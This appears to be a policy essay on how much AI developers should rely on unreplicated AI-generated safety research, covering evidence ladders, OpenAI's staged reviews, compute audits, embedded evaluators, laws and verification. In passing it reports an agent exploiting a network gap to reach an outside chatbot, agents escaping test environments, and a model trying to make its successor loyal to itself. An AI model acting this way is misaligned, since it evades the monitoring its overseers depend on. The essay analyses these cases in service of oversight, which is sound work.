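Accelerated drug approval comes closer to relying on an unvalidated finding. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it will probably help, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or feel better. This brought HIV drugs to patients much sooner.

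The confirmatory trials have a mixed record. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general counted 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials, 35 of which had trials past their planned completion date. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (*JAMA*, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs after more than five years and found that trials had confirmed a benefit to patients for only 20. The FDA had nevertheless given full approval to 29, so at least nine got it without that evidence. Ten had been withdrawn and seven were still undecided.

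Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019, a trial found that the drug did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

These figures show what happens when a company gets approval before it finishes testing a drug, though they do not show that early approval was a mistake, because some patients would have died waiting. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it approves the drug. An AI developer could similarly refuse to use a finding until someone has started to replicate it, and set a date when permission to use the finding expires unless the replication succeeds.

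### A ladder for the deception method

The ladder below applies the reliance rule and some of these practices to the deception method. It is a synthesis that no developer or regulator has proposed in this form.

| Use of the finding | What a false finding could cost | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | A few hours of reading | A full record of the work |
| Directing research | Weeks of experiments | Code that regenerates the scores; success on a test the agents had not seen |
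| Changing a research model's training | A spoiled model and false conclusions from studying it | Replication by a separate team; checks for side effects; a saved copy of the old version |
| Relaxing a safeguard for internal use | A deceptive model with access to company systems | Human review of the code and argument; tests on this model after all its training; a trial with limited access |
| Supporting a release | Harm to outsiders that nobody can undo | Months of internal use; correct predictions; reproduction by an outside assessor; a search for assumptions shared with other findings |
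| Letting the model assess its successor | Errors in every later safety judgement | A known success rate on planted faults; repeat assessments that do not depend on the model |

Each step produces some of the evidence required for the next, such as the months of internal use required before a release. These steps limit only how much a developer relies on the method, so a developer with good evidence that the method is harmless could still release a model trained with it, as long as the safety case does not depend on the method working.

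Using a model to judge its successor requires stronger evidence than releasing a model, because a mistake there weakens the checks themselves. If a released model lies to customers, people may still discover this with their own tests. If a model wrongly judges its successor to be honest, and the successor then judges the next model, the error can continue without anyone outside the chain noticing.

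The danger of a step also depends on the model's abilities. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model needed adequate safeguards before deployment if it reached the "High" level of a dangerous ability, and during development as well if it reached the "Critical" level. Training a "Critical" model in a laboratory could do more harm than releasing a weak one. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called its original framework obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Its vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, said the new requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

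### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a working version of graded requirements. It divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported.

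OpenAI's safeguards change from stage to stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. When staff start using a model for their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Containment then protects much less, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, filters for dangerous requests and monitoring.

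Before this second stage, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions. It also replays records of real programming work to see how the model behaves, and tests how easily people can monitor the model, for instance by reading its written reasoning. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and reviews the alerts from internal use, and outsiders test its most capable models.

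Some of these measures reduce the damage an error would do (*L* in the reliance rule) but not its probability (*p*). On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop until two and a half hours after that. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

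OpenAI's stages roughly match the steps on the ladder from changing a research model's training to release. But they grade what a model may do, and a model can pass a review partly because of a finding that nobody has replicated. There is also no separate stage for assessing a successor. OpenAI reviews itself, with an internal Safety Advisory Group that may examine the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees them. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leaders, who are under the most pressure to avoid delay, could reject the group's recommendations.

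OpenAI acknowledges that stronger evidence requirements slow its releases, but says they give it more confidence to proceed. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI becomes more complex in unexpected ways at each new level of capability.

OpenAI's leaders want other developers to follow rules similar to the company's own. They have proposed shared capability thresholds, and each developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before crossing one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not settle where the threshold lies or how to pass the check.

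### Should safety cases set the pace?

Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and must halt development if it cannot. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that this would slow AI too late and probably fail to stop dangerous models.

He asks the reader to imagine a magic box that always correctly predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even those predictions would not be enough to decide how fast to develop AI. A company could develop a dangerous algorithm, never deploy it, and lose it to thieves. Waiting until the box warns of harm would also be like driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. And other countries have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas one that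 slows down now is easier to trust because it has already made a sacrifice.

Developers can address part of this by checking safety earlier, as under OpenAI's proposal to require safety documents during training. Someone would then have to predict the abilities of a model that is still being trained, and a safe training run can still produce an algorithm worth stealing. Lifland and colleagues, who see more promise in safety cases, concede that narrow, short-term risk assessments would miss such effects.

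Westover's other main objection is that real auditors have no magic box. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to approve. Companies could then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Amodei, whose outline for legislation begins with required risk assessments, believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Westover's argument depends less on whether Amodei is right than on whether anyone could prove it to an auditor.

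Vague standards would also make favouritism easier. Lifland and colleagues agree that a government could punish a company it disliked by rejecting its safety case, and that nobody could prove the judgement was biased. By contrast, a limit on computing power applies equally to everyone, and auditors can more easily spot a company that breaks it. Lifland and colleagues also accept that companies would press assessors for approval and that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

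They still prefer safety cases if someone can run them well. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself. Slowing down would help a little, but the company needs to withdraw the model and fix the problem. A safety case would give the company a reason to do so, and to name in advance a person with the power to withdraw models. It would also reward a company for choosing a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much computing power.

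To make the judgements less arbitrary, Lifland and colleagues would take a weighted average of several outside assessors' estimates. Their example limit is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, or roughly one in 70,000 per hour. That is about 14,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure on an aircraft, for a far worse outcome. They call their own limit enormously high, but think even that might be extremely difficult to meet.

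Westover also worries that safety cases could hold AI back too long and let an adversary get ahead. This is consistent with his fear that auditors would approve too much, because unreliable judgements can be either too strict or too lenient.

In practice the two sides differ mostly about timing. Lifland and colleagues would start with simple limits and add risk thresholds later, because the thresholds need more preparation. Westover wants governments to impose blunt limits while researchers develop a science of risk assessment. He suggests barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for it at 10% of the level at the end of 2026. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face and other security failures are already enough evidence that going at full speed is unsafe.

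Developers can use the ladder without waiting for that science. To turn down an unreplicated finding, a reviewer only has to know that nobody has replicated it. But a developer could follow the ladder perfectly and still move too fast, because findings that pass every check may not be enough to make a model safe.

### How small decisions add up

A developer can also end up relying heavily on a finding without deciding to. Suppose an agent reports that a certain kind of question reveals when a model is lying. A researcher uses the finding to plan an experiment, which is a reasonable use of an unchecked result. Another team builds a test from the same questions. A year later, the developer uses that test to decide whether models are honest enough to release, and nobody remembers that the original result was never checked.

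The reliance rule does not prevent this when people apply it to one decision at a time. If *p* is 5%, *L* is $20 million and validation always works, checking the finding would cost $2 million and save $1 million on average, so skipping the check is correct. This remains true for a thousand such decisions if the losses add up. But suppose 20 of these findings become parts of one safety test that fails if any of them is wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the possible loss is the loss from a bad release.

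Dependence also makes it much more expensive to pause and check, whether a team has built its tools around a finding or can no longer do the work without its agents. If the cost of waiting, *D*, rises from $2 million to $200 million, the acceptable *p* for a $20 billion decision rises from 0.01% to 1%, even though the evidence has not improved. Because time was short, Anthropic used Claude to repair the software that was testing Claude, which may be an early example of this.

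The aviation software standard DO-178C requires a company that reuses old software for a more critical purpose to bring the evidence for it up to the higher level. An AI developer could similarly label each finding with the highest step of the ladder it has passed, and have a program warn anyone who tries to use it above that step. Reviewers could also trace a safety case back to the results it depends on, and treat any result without a label as unvalidated.

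Such labels would have to expire when conditions change. In the Health and Safety Executive's study, changes made after a system entered service were the main cause of about a fifth of the incidents. If the deception method passed six months of internal use in one model, it would not automatically keep that label in a successor model that was better at recognising tests.

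## Binding and verifiable commitments to pace

A developer can label its findings and refuse to rely on unvalidated ones, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does. Rivals are unlikely to slow down in return for a promise they cannot check. Whether a limit can become a firm commitment therefore depends on the evidence that compliance leaves and who can examine it.

### What outsiders can see

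Everyone can see when a company releases a model. A large training run is also hard to hide, because it takes thousands of chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons computing power is suitable for verification, including that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have much of it.

The evidence of whether a company has kept to a waiting period is in its internal records. Access logs show which model the research agents used each day, so an outsider who could read them would quickly notice a breach of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Anyone without that access has to rely on what the company says.

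Reliance is the hardest to observe. Suppose a manager reads the agents' paper on the deception method, feels reassured and approves a cut in monitoring. The company's systems record the cut, but perhaps nobody writes down the reason. Even the manager may not know how much the paper influenced the decision compared with everything else they had read.

### Audited disclosure of computing power

Larsen and Dean, who proposed the 15% cap on capability research, also described how a company could prove that it was keeping to one:

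1. *Logging.* The company records every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used, and whether the output goes into training.
2. *Classification.* AI and human reviewers mark each job as capability research or something else. The company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100 (a widely used Nvidia chip), and estimates how much capacity sat idle.
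3. *Publication.* The company publishes the share of computing power that went to each use.
4. *Audit.* An independent auditor checks the figures.

An auditor can catch false labels by sampling. Suppose a company falsely labels some capability experiments as safety research, and these make up 2% of the chip-hours in its log. If the auditor examines 150 jobs, chosen at random in proportion to their chip-hours, the chance of picking at least one mislabelled job is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. An auditor who recognises a false label only half the time needs to examine about 300 jobs to have the same chance of catching one.

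To detect jobs that the company never logged, the auditor has to compare the log with the number of chips, because sampling only covers logged jobs. A company with a million chips has 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logged jobs and idle time add up to only 700 million, the missing 20 million could have kept about 28,000 chips busy all month. The auditor needs an independent count of the chips, perhaps from suppliers' sales records or electricity use. A cloud company could confirm how many chips a developer rented and used, but some developers run their own data centres or have close ties to their cloud company.

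#### Separating safety from capability

The classification step is the weakest. Larsen and Dean count a job as capability research if it makes models any more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Some experiments on the deception method might count towards the cap, because a more honest agent is also more useful. A company close to its limit would then have a reason to drop them. A narrower definition would make it easier to relabel capability research as safety research.

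Larsen and Dean admit they cannot define the boundary precisely, but think the exact definition matters little as long as a company cannot use the other categories to make its models much more capable. Someone still has to judge this job by job, and if a company's own model does most of the judging, the auditor has to establish that the model is a trusted check.

Even the computing power behind a single model is difficult to count. Casper (2025) warns that thresholds based on cost or computing power are practical only with clear accounting standards, and that several ambiguities about what to include must be settled first. For example, if a company trains a small model on text that a larger model wrote, the count could include or omit the computing power used to train the larger model.

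Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that limits on computing power are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but seem fairly easy to game. Audited disclosure removes the simplest way to cheat, which is to hide or misreport some of the chips. Larsen and Dean point out that audited disclosure would also support almost every other kind of pacing, since a company could otherwise follow a safety rule on most of its chips and ignore it on the rest.

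### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. In September, Amodei announced that Anthropic would adopt embedded evaluators and called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pace. He compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes its arrangement with METR, which began in October. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access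 and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating gives some idea of how useful this access is. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that a small team spent 11 weeks on the study and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Anthropic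 said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is also a sensible aim for anyone who wants to slow the race.

#### How independent they are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot act as a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks these ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors.

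His point about authority is hard to answer. A bank supervisor has legal powers and stays whether or not the bank liked its last report. METR can publish criticism, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Anthropic also has about 930 people for each evaluator, based on a July LinkedIn count of 5,567.

Some evidence suggests that METR will disagree with a company that hosts it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published this disagreement after Anthropic had given it a private version of the report and a lot of other confidential data, though one disagreement does not prove independence.

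A more basic difficulty, according to Leicht, is that if AI systems rapidly build their own successors, embedded evaluators may not understand the process well enough to say whether it is safe. They would then be as short of validation capacity as the company's own staff, and six people could not make up the shortage. Evaluators can still check simpler things, such as whether the company kept to its waiting period.

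### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause because competitors might not pause too. A conditional pledge avoids this problem. A company might promise, for example, to keep capability research below 15% of its computing power as long as every company with comparable models does the same. The pledge has to name those companies and specify how to measure the share, and all of them have to accept the same auditor.

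Such a pledge can still be fragile, because one company that breaks the limit would release all the others. If four rivals each have an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The companies could make the pledge sturdier by loosening the limit in steps, perhaps from 15% to 20% when one rival defects. They could also give an accused company a month to correct its figures, so that an auditor's mistake does not end the agreement.

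In September 2026, five lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the leading AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" together and have third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They presented the framework as an addition to legislation, because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They left the terms to the companies, so they did not specify consequences for a company that broke them.

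### The instruments of 2026

The year's other proposals and rules range from an open letter to laws with heavy fines.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it asks for | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | Nobody | US support for building tools to pace AI | Nobody | Nothing |
| State legislators' call, September | Nobody yet | A pacing framework negotiated by the companies | Third parties | Left to the companies |
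| White House Accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and audits | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Leading US developers, if Congress passes it | Risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, a limit on the pace of progress | Government agencies, licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Government could block unacceptably risky models |
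| California's law, in force since January | Large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's law, in force from January 2027 | Large developers | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for these models since August | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | For the most capable models, assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on market access |

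Only the last three are law, and none of them limits the pace of AI development. For a company with $50 billion in annual turnover, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the largest Californian fine for a single violation.

#### The letter and the Accord

The July letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later, nearly half from Anthropic, and noted that xAI employees were conspicuously absent. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance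 for verifying a slowdown and holding everyone to the same rules.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a looser agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it again, and have independent board members oversee the results.

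Trump called the Accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described the Accord as only "a start", while presidential adviser David Sacks treated it as a success. The outside audits could be valuable, but a company could pass all of them while developing AI as fast as it liked.

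#### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's November outline would turn much of this into law. It would require audits and let the government block commercial releases and a company's internal training or use of a model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as wanting a well-defined process for these decisions, so that officials do not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

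The effect of this power would depend on when the government could use it. An earlier confidential draft from Anthropic would have allowed officials to block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Under that standard, a regulator would have to show that a model was dangerous, much as engineers before the Challenger launch were expected to show that launching was unsafe. A developer's failure to validate its safety research would probably not be enough by itself to justify blocking a model.

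The limit on how fast capabilities advance also needs a way to measure that speed. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A company accused of exceeding a legal limit could dispute any figure in that range, so a limit on computing power would be easier to enforce.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the outline has met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation and that a bipartisan vote large enough to override it is unlikely.

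#### The laws in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that developers already have to publish a framework for evaluating catastrophic risks and a system card for each leading model. Anthropic would add requirements for regular risk reports and independent evaluators. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. Leicht doubts that regular reports are frequent enough, because a lot could go wrong between reports in 2027.

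The EU's rules go further. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, and METR (2025) compared the code's requirements with California's. Signatories have to describe how they assess and reduce serious risks, and they commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework. But the Act exempts some research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption puts the agents that broke out of test environments outside the law's scope. According to Reuters, the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, which may test that view.

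### Whether any of this reaches reliance

None of these instruments mentions AI-generated safety research or requires anyone to validate it. A company could comply with all of them and still cut back its monitoring because of a paper that nobody had replicated.

California forbids AI developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly believed its agents' findings might well be exempt, and honest overconfidence is what Bowkis and colleagues warn about. The law also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger. This could matter because an employee who saw a decision being made may be the only person able to describe it.

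Under the Accord, an outside auditor should assess whether a company's controls work. An auditor who tests the monitoring directly might catch a false finding about it, but one who only reads the company's evidence could be misled by the finding too. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to help assess training processes as well as finished models, which would bring them closer to the research than any other instrument does.

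A company could make its reliance on AI-generated alignment research easier to check by committing not to relax any safeguard until it has recorded which findings justify the change and who validated each one. An embedded evaluator could then take a random sample of the changes, which the company's systems log anyway, and trace each back to the evidence. Timestamped records would make it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

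This rule would miss some cases. If a team decides not to build a stronger monitor because an agent's paper suggests it is unnecessary, no safeguard changes, so the evaluator has nothing to trace. An evaluator could catch some of these cases by identifying and checking the safety case's assumptions, but would still depend on the staff to say what had influenced them.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because customers would then get less or pay more. An agreement to delay better models could count as such a limit, even if everyone involved only wants to prevent a disaster. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust as an obstacle when he signed the July letter, and Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

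On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

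The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself, and several executives can call for a slowdown simply because they share an opinion. A conditional pledge is riskier, because if a company offers to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too, and they accept, the result is much more like a contract. The state legislators' framework would carry the same risk, since their statement does not protect the companies from federal antitrust law.

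An antitrust exemption would have drawbacks too, because companies could use safety as an excuse to postpone products they did not want to compete on, and customers could not easily tell when they were doing so. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

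Companies can take some steps without an antitrust exemption. Each can decide independently to publish audited figures or adopt a waiting period. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A law that imposed the same limits on every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

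### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." The term means that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself.

Some of the companies' proposals give critics reason for suspicion. OpenAI's framework for a federal law would override state laws, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), it specifies the override in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the framework depends on. Smaller AI companies have also complained that the government agreed with the large ones on a voluntary review of leading models and kept the rules private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

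A limit that looks fair can still protect the leading companies. If every company may spend 5% of its computing power on capability research, one with a million chips can use 50,000 and one with 100,000 can use 5,000. The smaller company can no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to this research.

Other parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-protection, because a company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting any federal law to be a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Amodei also says that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness.

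A rule can be good or bad whatever the motives of the people proposing it. Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture by having someone other than the companies set the thresholds and choose the auditors, and by exempting developers too small to pose the dangers the rule addresses.

### China and verification between states

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei would respond by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, blocking remote access to data centres and protecting model weights. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. These measures do not need China's consent and aim to hold it back while American companies slow down.

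Leicht thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress and the president may soon be willing to slow AI with or without a deal. Lifland and colleagues also suggest that starting with domestic rules may be good. Export controls could make a later agreement harder, though. The United Nations report describes computing power as contested because some countries already restrict exports of key hardware, and a government subject to those restrictions might see chip inspections as a further restriction.

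Cooperation between the US and China is modest so far. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help in an emergency, but it would not show either country how fast the other was advancing.

#### What rival states would have to prove

The US and China could try to prove particular claims to each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of proving that certain chips only run finished models and never train new ones.

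Published totals would not be enough to verify a commitment to pace. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a country could stay within a limit on total training while secretly developing AI, so inspectors need tamper-proof evidence about individual computing jobs. The country under inspection could record each job as it runs and immediately give inspectors a short digital fingerprint of the record. The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the job, but nobody can later produce a different record that matches it. Inspectors would then rerun a random sample of jobs on a machine that both sides trust and compare the results.

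Researchers are also working on security hardware for AI chips that would let a developer prove how it had used them without revealing its methods. Neither approach finds chips that a country never declared, so inspectors also need a way to search for hidden data centres.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty shows how far such inspections might have to go. The treaty would cover any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, where the treaty starts to require approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, which it prohibits. A cluster just under the limit is therefore not very dangerous now, but better algorithms would make it more dangerous. A technical body could lower the thresholds, and its director could do so temporarily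 in an emergency.

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve challenge inspections unanimously. If that rule has no exceptions, either country could veto inspections of its own sites, the ones its rival would most want to see.

Inspecting chips would also not show how much developers rely on AI-generated alignment research. A government could confirm that its rival had trained no model above the limit and still not know whether the rival's developers had validated the research behind their safety cases. To find out, it would have to read documents that probably contain commercial and military secrets.

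#### Developers outside any agreement

An agreement between two governments would not cover developers in other countries. But the largest of those developers need chips that only a few companies can make, and suppliers could refuse to sell to any developer that rejected inspections. This would work less well against a developer that already had enough chips or found a way to train capable models with fewer.

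Open models are harder to deal with because a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses it. If it publishes them during a waiting period, anyone with enough chips can use the model for AI research the same day, including developers who never agreed to wait.
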